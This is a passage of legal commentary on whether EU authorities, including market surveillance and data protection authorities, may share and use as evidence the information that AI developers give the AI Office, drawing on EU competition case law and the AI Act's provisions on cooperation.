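The case also gives developers a reason to be wary of administrative promises. The Commission had imposed the restriction in one letter and withdrew it in another. The judges faulted how it withdrew the restriction but did not hold that it had to keep it. A firewall that consists only of an AI Office policy might be as easy to withdraw.

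### Information from a national tax investigation

The General Court, the EU's lower court, has let the Commission use documents from a national tax investigation as evidence of a cartel. Italy's customs and finance police found the documents at the home and office of an employee of Pacific Fruit Company Italy, a banana importer, and sent them to the Commission in July 2007. According to Raes and Sabbadini (2015), in *Exotic Fruits (Bananas)*, the public prosecutor in Rome authorised the transfer. The Commission used the documents to help prove price fixing, and it fined Pacific and two other companies €8.9 million. The court cut the fine to €6.7 million because the Commission had not proved that the infringement lasted as long as it claimed.

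The companies appealed, relying on Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003. It allows competition authorities to exchange information and use it in evidence, but only for the subject for which the sender collected it. If that condition also applied to information from the tax police, the Commission could not use tax papers to prove a cartel. In *FSL and Others v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to extend the condition. It reasoned that Article 12 exists to make exchanges between competition authorities easier and does not express a general rule against using information that other national authorities obtained for other purposes. Such a rule, it found, would excessively hamper the Commission.

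The companies also argued that using the documents for a new purpose could irreparably damage their defence. The Court of Justice replied that EU law leaves parties free to bring any evidence, and that evidence is assessed only on its credibility. The EU courts have no power to rule on whether the Italian authorities had acted lawfully in sending the documents, because that was a question of national law.

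Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in the case, expected its judgment to matter beyond cartels. *Chiquita cartel case paves way for European evidence swaps*, an article in the trade publication FreshPlaza, reports that she wrote it would open the way to cooperation with "administrative bodies active in other areas".

In FSL the Commission could use another authority's papers as evidence, while in Spanish Banks the Spanish authorities could not, probably because different laws governed how the information was collected. The Spanish banks had given their information to the Commission under an EU regulation, and EU law limited what recipients could do with it. The Italian police had collected the papers in FSL under Italian law, and nobody had established that Italian law forbade the transfer. If that explanation is right, Spanish Banks is the closer precedent for information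 a developer gives the AI Office, because the AI Act is EU law. FSL is closer where a national police force or tax authority sends the Commission its own papers about a developer.

The General Court also admitted a document from the Commission's earlier inspection of the banana trade. Raes and Sabbadini's conclusion that the Commission can, as a rule, use a document from one inspection in a later case seems too broad. The passage of the judgment they describe is about opening a new investigation to verify information found by chance. In PVC II, the Court of Justice expressly said that the Commission may not directly use a document from one proceeding as evidence in another.

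### Evidence found by following a lead

A document that an authority may not use as evidence might still lead the authority to a witness or a database that proves the same facts. If the authority obtained the document lawfully, EU law generally lets it use the new evidence. The permission to follow leads in Dow Benelux and Spanish Banks would have little practical effect if authorities could not use the evidence they found that way.

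The rules differ if the authority collected the information unlawfully. In March 2011, the Commission inspected the railway company Deutsche Bahn over rebates on electricity for trains. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids*, a commentary on the case, the Commission had briefed its inspectors just beforehand about a separate complaint against the company. The inspectors found documents that pointed to a possible infringement involving Deutsche Bahn's subsidiary DUSS. The Commission ordered a second inspection while they were still in the building, and a third in July.

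The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the Commission could follow up an accidental discovery, but that the first inspection was irregular because inspectors had been briefed on a complaint the inspection order did not mention. Deutsche Bahn therefore could not know the full subject of the inspection. The Court also set aside the two later inspection orders, as Eurojus' *The appeal judgement in Deutsche Bahn AG (C-583/13P)* reports. The ruling did little else to limit the Commission's powers, as the title of Van Bael & Bellis' *ECJ largely confirms EU Commission's dawn raid powers* indicates.

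A later railway case shows that a defect in the first inspection doesn't always invalidate the second. In 2016, the Commission inspected the Czech company České dráhy over suspected predatory pricing. It inspected the company again two months later because of three documents it had found, according to Cuatrecasas' *České dráhy saga*. The General Court annulled part of the first inspection order, as Houthoff's *Competition Litigation* notes. But it left the second order in place, and the Court of Justice upheld the General Court's judgments in 2020.

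Suppose the AI Office asks a developer about its training data and gives systemic risk as the purpose, but a data protection authority has privately asked the Office to look for patients' records. The developer could cite Deutsche Bahn and argue that the request concealed its real purpose, but it would first have to find out about the private request. Dow learned what had prompted its own inspection only by chance, between the written stage of its case and the hearing.

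The companies in FSL tried to apply Deutsche Bahn to transfers between authorities. The Italian police had sent the Commission two pages of notes, and the Commission found another copy when it inspected Pacific in November 2007. The companies argued that if the police had sent the notes illegally, the second copy was unusable too, because the transfer had led to the inspection. The Court of Justice did not have to decide this, since nobody had established that the transfer was illegal. It therefore remains unclear whether an authority can use evidence it collected under its own powers after an unlawful tip from another authority.

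EU law determines whether the AI Office collected information lawfully and whether a national authority may use the AI Office's papers as evidence. If the national authority instead follows a lead from those papers and gathers its own evidence, under Spanish Banks, national law governs whether that evidence is admissible, as long as the authority also complies with EU law. The outcome for a developer may therefore depend on whether the Member State's courts exclude evidence derived from an unlawful transfer.

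### Whether the rule applies to the AI Act

Article 75a(8), which the Omnibus added, expressly limits the purposes for which information about AI systems can be used, so the competition cases apply most easily to that information. An authority enforcing another law could use what the AI Office collects under Article 75a as a lead but not as evidence, unless another provision allows it.

The developer of a model has a harder argument to make, because the AI Act has a purpose clause for systems but none for models. It can still argue from Spanish Banks, which dealt with the same kind of gap in Regulation 17. That regulation's purpose clause covered answers to requests and material from inspections, but not notifications. The Court of Justice still limited the use of the banks' notification to the procedure for which they had submitted it. It relied on the rights of the defence and professional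 secrecy, and refused to read the legislators' silence as a decision to give companies less protection.

The developer can also point to the Treaty, because in Spanish Banks the Court of Justice interpreted Regulation 17 together with the Treaty article on professional secrecy. That article is now Article 339 TFEU, which applies under the AI Act too. The Court treated the duty in Regulation 17 to state the purpose of a request and the limit on later use as two requirements of the same rights of defence. Article 91 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to state the purpose of a request.

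An authority that wanted the information would reply that the judges were filling a small gap in a regulation that already had a general approach to competition files. Notifying an agreement also gave a company immunity from Commission fines for what it did under the agreement afterwards, and the Court of Justice thought that national penalties based on the notification would undermine that bargain. Nothing in the AI Act quite matches that immunity. A developer that reports a serious incident gets none. If a company signs the Code of Practice, the Commission must take its commitments into account when it sets a fine, but that is a much smaller benefit.

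The authority could also cite FSL, where the Court of Justice declined to turn one purpose clause into a general rule and stressed that EU law leaves parties free to bring any evidence. This is a serious objection, but FSL concerned papers that a national authority had collected under national law, and it didn't overrule Spanish Banks. By the time of FSL, legislators had changed the outcome of Spanish Banks for competition authorities by expressly empowering them, in Article 12, to exchange information and use it in evidence. This supports the developer's view that authorities need an express power.

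The EU courts would probably apply the Spanish Banks rule to answers that the Commission demands from a model developer under Article 91. An outside authority could then use those answers to decide whether to investigate, but not to prove its case. The argument is nearly as strong for technical documentation and incident reports, because the developer supplies them under particular articles of the AI Act and a court can infer their purpose from those articles.

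An express provision overrides the rule, so the exact wording of each provision on sharing information matters. In Spanish Banks, a duty to send copies to national authorities did not let them use the copies as evidence. A provision in the AI Act that only allows authorities to exchange information should likewise not let them use it as evidence. Article 77 goes further, because it provides for exchanges that are necessary to enforce other EU legislation. A fundamental-rights authority could reasonably treat that as permission to use what it receives as evidence.

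The law is least certain for papers that a developer volunteers. Volunteering them does not settle the matter, since the Spanish banks had also chosen to notify. But the banks used an official form for a defined procedure, and nothing in the form suggested that anyone except the Commission would use the information. A developer that emails the AI Office an account of an accident may have no such procedure to point to.

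Even if the rule applies to models, another authority with its own power to demand documents can usually avoid it by making a new request, as the Commission did in PVC II. This works only for information the developer still has. When the AI Office evaluates a model with the developer's logs switched off, the evaluators' notes may be the only record of some results. A national authority that learned of those results could try to reproduce them if it had the power to run its own tests. Without that power, its case might depend on whether it could use the notes.

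## National market surveillance authorities

National market surveillance authorities enforce the same law as the AI Office, so they have a stronger claim to its information than authorities that enforce other laws. Under Spanish Banks, a national authority needs an express provision before it can use the Commission's papers as evidence. Market surveillance authorities receive information under several provisions of the AI Act, some of which are much clearer than others about what the authorities may do with it.

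The table lists the main ones. The "home authority" is the market surveillance authority of the Member State where the provider or its legal representative is located.

| Provision | What sets it off | What the national authority gets | Deadline | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(3) | A reasoned request from an authority that can't finish a high-risk case | Model information that the AI Office considers relevant | 30 days | Must bear on whether the system complies; Article 78 confidentiality |
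| Article 88(2) | A request from an authority | Help from the Commission's powers over model developers | None | Necessary and proportionate to the authority's tasks under the Act |
| Article 75(1a) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | "Relevant information", for the home authority | "Promptly" | None express on use |
| Article 75a(3) | Any request for information about a system | A copy of the request, for the home authority | None | Covers the questions only |
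| Article 75(1d) | A plan to ban, restrict, withdraw or recall a system | Notice of the plan, for the authority of each market affected | Before the decision | None express on use |
| Article 75a(7) | Monitoring with the help of appointed experts | The information obtained, for the "relevant" authorities | None | Use only for the purpose of the Act |
| Article 55(1)(c) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The developer's own report, "as appropriate" | Without undue delay | None express on use |
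| Article 75(2a) | A case that the AI Office takes up at an authority's request | Updates on major developments and the outcome | First reply within four months | No confidential information |

### Model information for a high-risk case

Suppose a national authority is investigating a recruitment tool that invents qualifications when it summarises CVs. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority can demand the tool's documentation and the data used to train and test it. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and the documents and tests have proved insufficient. But the tool's maker may have built it on another company's model and know little about how that company trained the model.

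The authority could then approach the model's developer, and may be able to order it to answer. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on product surveillance, lets authorities demand information from "economic operators". Article 74 of the AI Act extends that term to every operator listed in Article 2(1) of the Act, including developers of general-purpose models. A developer would object that Article 88 makes the Commission the only supervisor of models.

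Article 75(3) lets an authority avoid this dispute. If it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system complies with the Act. This gives the AI Office some control over what it sends, so it could supply the results of tests on CVs and withhold the rest of the developer's Model Report. But a firewall policy could not override its duty to supply what it considers relevant.

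The AI Office may have grounds to refuse some requests. Article 75(3) applies the procedure in Chapter VI of Regulation 2019/1020, which governs requests between national authorities. An authority may refuse a request in duly justified cases if the applicant hasn't shown that it needs the information, or if complying would "substantially impair" the receiving authority's own work. The AI Office could argue that developers would stop volunteering accounts of accidents if it passed them on. This argument is plausible for documents that developers volunteer, but weak for those they must supply. The AI Office would also have to justify each refusal, so a general policy would not be enough.

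Chapter VI also requires an authority to investigate if it is asked for information it doesn't have, so a national case can lead to a new demand on the developer. Article 88(2) provides a more direct route. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, national authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate to help with their tasks under the Act. Those powers include information requests and evaluations. If the Commission gives the national case as the purpose of its request, the developer would have little basis to object later that the national authority used the answers for another purpose.

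The national authority can probably use what it receives under Article 75(3) as evidence. The AI Office supplies the information so that the authority can establish whether a system breaks the rules, and Article 14(5) of Regulation 2019/1020 lets market surveillance authorities use any document, finding or statement as evidence in their investigations. Together, these provisions should meet the requirements of the Court of Justice's judgment in Spanish Banks.

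In most cases the evidence would count against the maker of the tool, because a national authority can't fine a model developer for breaching the duties on models. The developer is itself at risk if it built the tool in a field that the Omnibus left to national authorities, such as medical devices or critical infrastructure. A Model Report it wrote for the AI Office could help a national authority prove that the developer's own product breaks the high-risk rules.

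A developer's secrets could also be revealed in a case against another company. Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and normally give the company concerned at least ten working days to respond. If it takes the recruitment tool off the market because of a flaw in the model, it has to explain the flaw to the tool's maker, who may be both a customer and a competitor of the developer. Article 78 still protects the developer's secrets, so the authority would have to explain the flaw while revealing as little as possible.

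### What authorities can ask for before December 2027

National authorities will have little use for Article 75(3) until the high-risk rules start to apply, in December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028. Even then, under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that a company launched in 2026 and sells only to private employers could therefore stay outside Article 75(3) for years. The incident rule in Article 75(1a) also covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect will be delayed.

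Article 88(2) has no such restriction. Under the Omnibus, the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first rules for high-risk systems apply. A national authority enforcing the ban against an app that runs on another company's general-purpose model could ask the Commission to test that model. Article 88(2) doesn't expressly let the Commission share the results with the authority, but its help would be of little use otherwise.

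The provisions on copies of requests and on monitoring also apply now, because they cover any system the AI Office supervises. National authorities can therefore receive information even about an ordinary chatbot that is not high-risk.

### Incidents and cases that the AI Office handles

When a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision causes a serious incident, the provider reports it to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 73* generally allows 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the full one later. Because the AI Office must pass on the relevant information promptly, the home authority may receive the provider's first guess at the cause before the provider has checked it.

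Under the ordinary rule, a provider reports an incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. Article 75(1a) replaces that rule for systems under the AI Office, so the home authority informed about an incident may be in a different country. If such a system contributes to a death in Portugal and its provider has its legal representative in Ireland, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one. If the incident infringes fundamental rights, Article 73(7) also requires the AI Office to inform the national authorities that protect those rights.

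It is not obvious what the home authority should do with the information, since only the AI Office enforces the Act against the provider of that system. The authority may need it to assist the AI Office, or to supervise the hospitals and employers that use the system, since most of these remain under national supervision. Article 75(1a) doesn't define "relevant", so the AI Office could reasonably send only what those tasks require. A policy of describing the system, the harm and the urgent precautions, but withholding the provider's analysis of its own mistakes, could protect the provider without contradicting the Act.

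The AI Office has less discretion under Article 75a(7), which requires it to share monitoring results (full text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*). The duty covers work by outside experts and by experts, investigators and auditors whom the AI Office borrows from national authorities with those authorities' agreement. The text contains no exception for confidential material. Staff on loan will in any case return to their national authorities knowing what they saw.

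National officials may also collect the information themselves. Under Article 75a(5), the AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection or other fact-finding on its behalf. If the Office sends its own inspectors, it must still tell the home authority beforehand.

Article 75(2a) is much more protective. When the AI Office takes up a case at a national authority's request, its updates on major developments must leave out confidential information. Examples of such developments in recital 34 of the Omnibus include the opening of proceedings, a fine and the recall of a system, and an authority could learn about most of these from a press release.

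The updates go to the country's single point of contact, which may not be the authority that asked for the case. This may be why the legislators kept confidential material out of the updates. In Ireland, the single point of contact is the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

A developer could argue that the AI Office must not use Article 75a(7) to send a national authority information that it has to leave out of an update on the same case. This argument would be hard to win, because the legislators adopted both provisions in the same regulation and attached the restriction only to the updates. An authority might therefore receive detailed monitoring results even though the official update on the case contains almost no information.

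None of these provisions requires the AI Office to notify the developer of a transfer, so the developer may never find out what the authority received. Under Article 75d(2), a company facing a decision on its system can see the AI Office's file, but not the correspondence between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office may still disclose information it needs to prove an infringement, but the file will usually not show which leads it passed to another authority.

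Under Article 55(1)(c), by contrast, developers themselves send incident reports about models to national authorities "as appropriate". The law firm Latham & Watkins describes this as a duty to notify both the AI Office and national authorities, and notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incident reports doesn't address it. "As appropriate" suggests that some incidents need to be reported only to the AI Office, but the Act doesn't specify which. A cautious developer might send its reports to every national authority that could have an interest. Any AI Office firewall would then not protect those reports, because the national authorities would have their own copies.

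### How information spreads between national authorities

Once one market surveillance authority has the information, authorities in other Member States can get it from that authority instead of the AI Office. Under Article 22 of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority that can't finish an investigation without the information may ask a counterpart in a Member State where access to it can be enforced. The counterpart must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, unless it refuses on one of the two grounds described above. It doesn't have to consult the AI Office or the developer first.

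If the German authority has used a developer's test results in its case against the recruitment tool, Article 11(6) allows the French authority to use them in its own case "without any further formal requirements". The French authority may not need the results, because once one national authority has decided that a product is non-compliant, Article 11(9) requires the others to presume that it is, unless their own investigation leads them to the opposite conclusion.

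Authorities also share a database, which the Commission runs under Article 34. After an in-depth check of a product, they must enter their test reports, the corrective action companies took and any readily available reports of injuries. Other market surveillance authorities, the Commission and the bodies that control products at the EU's borders have access. A test report that quotes the AI Office's information about a model could therefore reach authorities that had no part in the original case. The public can see part of the database, but that part is meant for key information for end users, and the confidentiality rules still apply.

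Information can also spread through joint investigations. Article 74(11) of the AI Act lets the Commission and national authorities propose them for high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two Member States. Under Article 9 of Regulation 2019/1020, a participating authority may use what it learns from a joint investigation in any non-compliance investigation it undertakes.

"Non-compliance" in that regulation means a breach of any of the EU product laws it covers, including those on toys, radio equipment and AI. If model information showed an authority that an AI toy might overheat, the authority could probably use it under the toy rules. The purpose limit in paragraph 8 should prevent this for information that the AI Office collected under Article 75a, because that limit is the more specific rule. For information about models, a developer would have to rely on Spanish Banks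 to object, and the authority would reply that Regulation 2019/1020 provides the express permission required by that judgment.

### Requests through the scientific panel

A national authority may also draw on a developer's documents without receiving them, through the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities under the AI Act. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025), an authority that wants the panel's help must state its purpose and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. It may ask only in connection with market surveillance under the AI Act. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, considering the panel's capacity and the need for all Member States to have access to it. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints three experts from the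 panel.

The experts may be unable to answer without documents from the model's developer. If the panel asks for them, the AI Office considers whether demanding them is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. It may then prepare a formal request under Article 91 for the Commission to send, and give the panel access to the reply.

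In the recruitment case, the panel could read the developer's test results and advise the national authority that the model often invents facts about job applicants. The authority would then have an expert opinion based on the documents without receiving them. A firewall that only stopped the AI Office from handing over documents would not prevent this. The AI Office could protect the developer better by agreeing with the panel beforehand how much detail the panel's advice may contain.

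### Authorities with two roles

Many governments have given AI Act enforcement to bodies that already enforce other laws. Such a body doesn't need a legal gateway to pass a file between its own offices. The rules on use still apply, so when enforcing another law, it can use information covered by Article 75a(8) or Spanish Banks only as a lead.

The AI Act itself creates some of these double roles. Under Article 74(6), financial supervisors normally also supervise the high-risk AI systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. Germany's financial supervisor is BaFin. If a bank's credit-scoring system runs on a general-purpose model, BaFin could obtain information about the model through Article 75(3) while also supervising the bank's risk management.

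Under Article 74(7), national authorities that supervise banks in the EU's joint supervisory system should report to the European Central Bank, without delay, anything from their market surveillance that may interest it as a banking supervisor. The developer is unlikely to be the target. But the central bank might press banks to stop using a model it considered unreliable, and the developer could then lose customers without any authority having opened a case against it.

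Germany gave most of the remaining work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecommunications, energy and other networks. The implementing law entered into force on 29 July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The agency's new tasks include supervising AI in radio equipment, critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It is also Germany's single point of contact and central complaints office. A bill in the Bundestag to implement the Data Act, the EU law on access to data from connected devices, named the agency as an enforcer of that law.

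The agency's most visible internal separation is a special chamber for AI systems in sensitive public fields, such as law enforcement, migration and justice. The AI Act requires the market surveillance authority for these systems to be a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence. Under section 4 of Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the chamber takes no instructions from anyone, and agency staff working for the chamber answer only to its members.

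However, the three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents, and the chamber uses the agency's staff and equipment. Section 4 protects the chamber's decisions from outside pressure but has no rule on what the members or staff may do with the information in their other work. The ordinary agency, rather than the chamber, supervises recruitment tools.

Other parts of the law encourage cooperation. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur must help the AI Act authorities work with each other and with other authorities whose responsibilities are affected. The complaints office must forward a complaint to a fundamental-rights authority if the complaint also falls within that authority's remit. These duties give officials regular occasions to learn what their colleagues are working on, but officials must still respect any limit on the purposes for which information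 may be used.

Some smaller countries have given AI Act duties to an authority that also enforces other laws likely to affect AI developers. Latvia's single point of contact under the AI Act is its consumer protection authority, according to the European Commission. If that authority learned from an AI Act case that a company had advertised a chatbot as accurate despite poor test results, it would already have officials who deal with misleading advertising.

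In Luxembourg the single point of contact is the data protection authority, though the Commission's list still showed that choice as awaiting final adoption in April 2026. Suppose this authority asks the AI Office about the model behind a medical triage tool and learns that the developer trained it on a patients' forum. The authority could start a GDPR investigation without telling anyone else. It could use the information as a lead and order the developer under the GDPR to provide the records it needs as evidence.

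## Data protection authorities and GDPR enforcement

A data protection authority that does not also enforce the AI Act has to either request information from a market surveillance authority under Article 77 of the AI Act or obtain it directly using its GDPR powers. Those powers are broad enough that a restriction in Article 77 gives a developer little protection.

### Article 77 before and after the Omnibus

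Article 77 of the Act gives national bodies that enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights certain rights to information. *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025) criticises the provision's original wording for leaving unclear which bodies qualify. Data protection authorities clearly qualify, because recital 157 names them.

Under the 2024 text, which still appears in the European Commission's *Article 77*, such a body could ask the company directly for any documentation created or maintained under the Act that it needed for its mandate. It only had to inform the market surveillance authority. This power covered only the high-risk systems in Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment and border control, so a data protection authority could not have used it to ask about an ordinary chatbot.

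The direct right never took effect, because the Omnibus rewrote the first paragraph of Article 77 six days before the article was due to apply. That date was 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III | No such restriction |
| Material covered | Documentation | Information and documentation |
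| Whom to ask | Anyone who holds it, including the company | The relevant market surveillance authority |
| Main condition | Necessary for the requesting body's mandate | The same |
| Fetching material from the company | Not needed | The market surveillance authority must do it where necessary (1a) |
| Exchange of information | No express duty | Where necessary to enforce the AI Act and the other EU law (1b) |
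| Technical tests | High-risk systems only | The same |

The new wording refers to material "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority", a clumsy phrase that could mean the authority's own papers or a company's papers that the authority passes on. It probably means both, since paragraph 1a requires the authority to request material from the provider or deployer (the organisation using the system) where necessary.

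Suppose a data protection authority suspects that a recruitment tool infers applicants' illnesses from gaps in their CVs. It can ask the market surveillance authority for any test reports that authority has on the tool and for the maker's technical documentation. If the market surveillance authority doesn't have the documentation, it must get it from the maker without undue delay. If these documents don't show whether the tool breaks data protection law, the data protection authority can ask for a technical test and take part in it.

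In *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) welcomed the wider range of systems but objected to the new procedure. It feared that market surveillance authorities would delay requests and filter the answers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, were less hostile. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January, they welcomed a single point of contact because it would reduce the burden on companies. But they wanted market surveillance authorities only to pass requests on, without judging whether a request was necessary or proportionate. They also asked for prompt answers, a workable procedure for cross-border requests and a statement that data protection authorities would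 keep their existing powers.

The legislators accepted the requests for prompt answers and for the statement on existing powers. They did not add a cross-border procedure or limit market surveillance authorities to passing on requests. Paragraph 1a makes access subject to the conditions in Article 77, including necessity, so a market surveillance authority can probably refuse a request unrelated to data protection. It would have a weaker case for deciding which documents a data protection authority needs, because paragraph 1 preserves the requesting body's independence.

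### Whether Article 77 applies to the AI Office

If a developer builds an assistant on its own model, the AI Office is normally the only authority that enforces the AI Act against it. A data protection authority that wants the assistant's file would have to ask the AI Office. Whether the data protection authority can use Article 77 to do so depends on whether the AI Office counts as the "relevant market surveillance authority".

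The data protection authority would first cite Article 75a(1), which gives the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority in the section of the Act that includes Article 77. Recital 33 of the Omnibus, as adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, refers to "all of the powers and responsibilities" of such an authority, and granting access under Article 77 is one of those responsibilities. The 2024 text of Article 77(1) referred to the market surveillance authority "of the Member State concerned", but the new text omits those words, and recital 36 refers to the "competent" authority. For the developer's assistant, the competent authority is the AI Office.

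If data protection authorities could not send Article 77 requests to the AI Office, they would have nobody to ask under that article for the developer's own documentation on some of the most widely used AI products. That would be odd, because the change was meant to reinforce cooperation, according to recital 36.

The AI Office could answer that the Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national authority, as Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note. Article 75a(1) gives the Office such an authority's powers, but the word "responsibilities" appears only in the recital, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles don't contain. Article 77 also lacks a provision putting the AI Office in the place of national authorities. The drafters included one in Article 57(3a), which lets the Office set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI systems under supervision before they go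 on sale, and provides that references to national authorities in that chapter mean the AI Office where relevant.

The data protection authority has the better argument. Recital 33 can't create a duty, but a court can use it to interpret the word "relevant". Article 75(1a) already requires the AI Office to tell the bodies covered by Article 77 about some serious incidents. It would be strange if a data protection authority had a right to hear of an incident but no right to ask for the file. Still, the definition is an obstacle. Until a court rules on the point, the AI Office could refuse requests in good faith, and a firewall policy could require its staff to do so.

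After a refusal, a data protection authority could still seek information from other sources. Article 77 clearly applies to national market surveillance authorities, which receive copies of the AI Office's information requests, some incident information and the results of monitoring by appointed experts. They also supervise most organisations that use the assistant, such as hospitals and employers. A data protection authority could ask for a hospital's records of how the assistant performed, including anything the developer had told the hospital.

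### Whether enforcing the GDPR serves the purpose of the AI Act

If Article 77 does apply to the AI Office, the developer can instead rely on Article 75a(8), which restricts the use of information collected under that article to "the purpose of this Regulation". The developer would argue that a GDPR fine serves the purpose of a different regulation.

The developer can cite Recital 33, which forbids circumventing the conditions on the AI Office's specific powers. Handing the developer's answers to a GDPR enforcer under a general duty to cooperate looks like a way of doing that. The developer can also cite Recital 32, which deals with AI systems in very large online platforms. It allows information obtained under the AI Act to be used to enforce the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. The legislators evidently saw enforcing another law as a separate purpose, even where the Commission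 enforces both.

The data protection authority would reply that a transfer under Article 77 is a use for the purpose of the AI Act. According to Recital 36, Article 77 aims to enable fundamental-rights authorities to fulfil their mandates, and a data protection authority's mandate is to enforce data protection law. The AI Office uses Article 75a to collect most of its information about systems, so if paragraph 8 prevented GDPR enforcers from using that material, Article 77 would give them little of value from the AI Office.

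It could also argue that recital 33 does not apply here. Article 75a restricts how the AI Office gathers information, but it has no rules on cooperation with fundamental-rights authorities. Under that recital, the AI Office may still rely on types of general power that the new provisions do not specify.

Neither argument is conclusive. The data protection authority's argument is slightly stronger, because Article 77 expressly covers enforcing other laws, whereas recital 32 concerns only the Digital Services Act. Its argument is strongest for a document that the AI Office requests on its behalf under paragraph 1a, because the AI Office would have to give the GDPR investigation as the purpose of the request, and the company would know from the start why it was being asked. The argument is weaker for answers that employees gave during an AI Office inspection into something else.

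Even if the developer won on this point, the data protection authority could still use the information as a lead.

### Information about models

Article 77 does not let a data protection authority demand the AI Office's files on a model. The AI Office collects those files under Articles 91 and 92, which are in a different section of the Act. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority only over AI systems. For models, it acts under the Commission's exclusive competence in Article 88, so there is no "relevant market surveillance authority" to ask. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler regretted in 2025 that fundamental-rights bodies had no access to documentation on general-purpose AI. The Omnibus has since given these bodies access for products such as chatbots, but not for the models those products use.

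Some model information can still reach a data protection authority through a national market surveillance authority. If the market surveillance authority investigating the recruitment tool obtains the model's bias tests from the AI Office under Article 75(3), it holds them under the AI Act, and a data protection authority can then request them under Article 77. The EDPB and EDPS similarly noted that a market surveillance authority answering a fundamental-rights body might itself need the AI Office's help in the circumstances covered by Article 75(3).

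A market surveillance authority could not use Article 75(3) solely to obtain information for another authority, because it must need the information for its own case. The AI Office might also decide that how a developer filtered its training data has little to do with how a recruitment tool ranks applicants.

A data protection authority might instead rely on the EU treaties, which require the Member States and the EU to assist each other in good faith. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice applied this duty of sincere cooperation to national competition and data protection authorities. But it is hard to treat this general duty as the express permission that Spanish Banks requires.

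The Joint Opinion notes that the EDPS supervises how the AI Office handles personal data, which gives the EDPS a separate way to see information from developers. If a developer gives the AI Office a sample of training data that contains patients' names, the EDPS can check whether the AI Office stores it lawfully and may see the sample while doing so. The EDPS cannot fine the developer, and it is bound by professional secrecy. But the data protection rules for EU institutions also require it to cooperate with national data protection authorities, so they may learn of a problem through the EDPS.

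### Incidents that the AI Office must report

Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warned that Article 77 might create only "hypothetical powers", because a right to ask for information is of little use to an authority that doesn't know anything has gone wrong. Article 73(7) partly solves this problem. When a market surveillance authority receives a report of an incident that infringed EU law protecting fundamental rights, it must inform the bodies covered by Article 77. Article 75(1a) applies this rule to the AI Office for the high-risk systems it supervises.

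For example, if a developer's own recruitment assistant disclosed one applicant's medical history to another, the developer would have to report the incident to the AI Office, which would then have to inform data protection authorities. A firewall could not override this duty, but the AI Office can decide how much to tell the authorities because Article 73(7) doesn't specify what the notice must contain.

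The provision requires the notice "upon receiving" the report but sets no deadline. IHREC wanted the Commission's guidance to specify notice on the same or next working day, with details to follow. It also wanted authorities to tell fundamental-rights bodies about possible risks before deciding whether to open their own case.

The notice could go to many bodies, because Article 73(7) refers to the Article 77 bodies in general, not only to those with an interest in the incident. Ireland alone has designated nine. The AI Office could reasonably read the provision as requiring notice only to bodies whose mandate the incident affects, but even then an incident in several countries could require notifying many bodies.

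For some providers, every incident report they owe under these rules will go to fundamental-rights bodies. If a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights, which are the incidents the AI Office must pass on to those bodies. When the European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents (2025), it asked for comments on how the reporting rules fit together.

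No similar duty exists for incidents involving models. Under Article 55, a developer may have to inform national competent authorities, but a data protection authority counts as one only if it also enforces the AI Act. A firewall could therefore still stop the AI Office from telling a data protection authority about a model incident, but it wouldn't affect what the authority asks the developer.

### Demanding the same documents under the GDPR

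Under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. Data protection authorities keep all their powers over AI developers, and recital 36 of the Omnibus confirms that they may still request information directly from companies. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, told members of the European Parliament that data protection authorities have "full access to their supervisory toolbox", including for systems that are not high-risk (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

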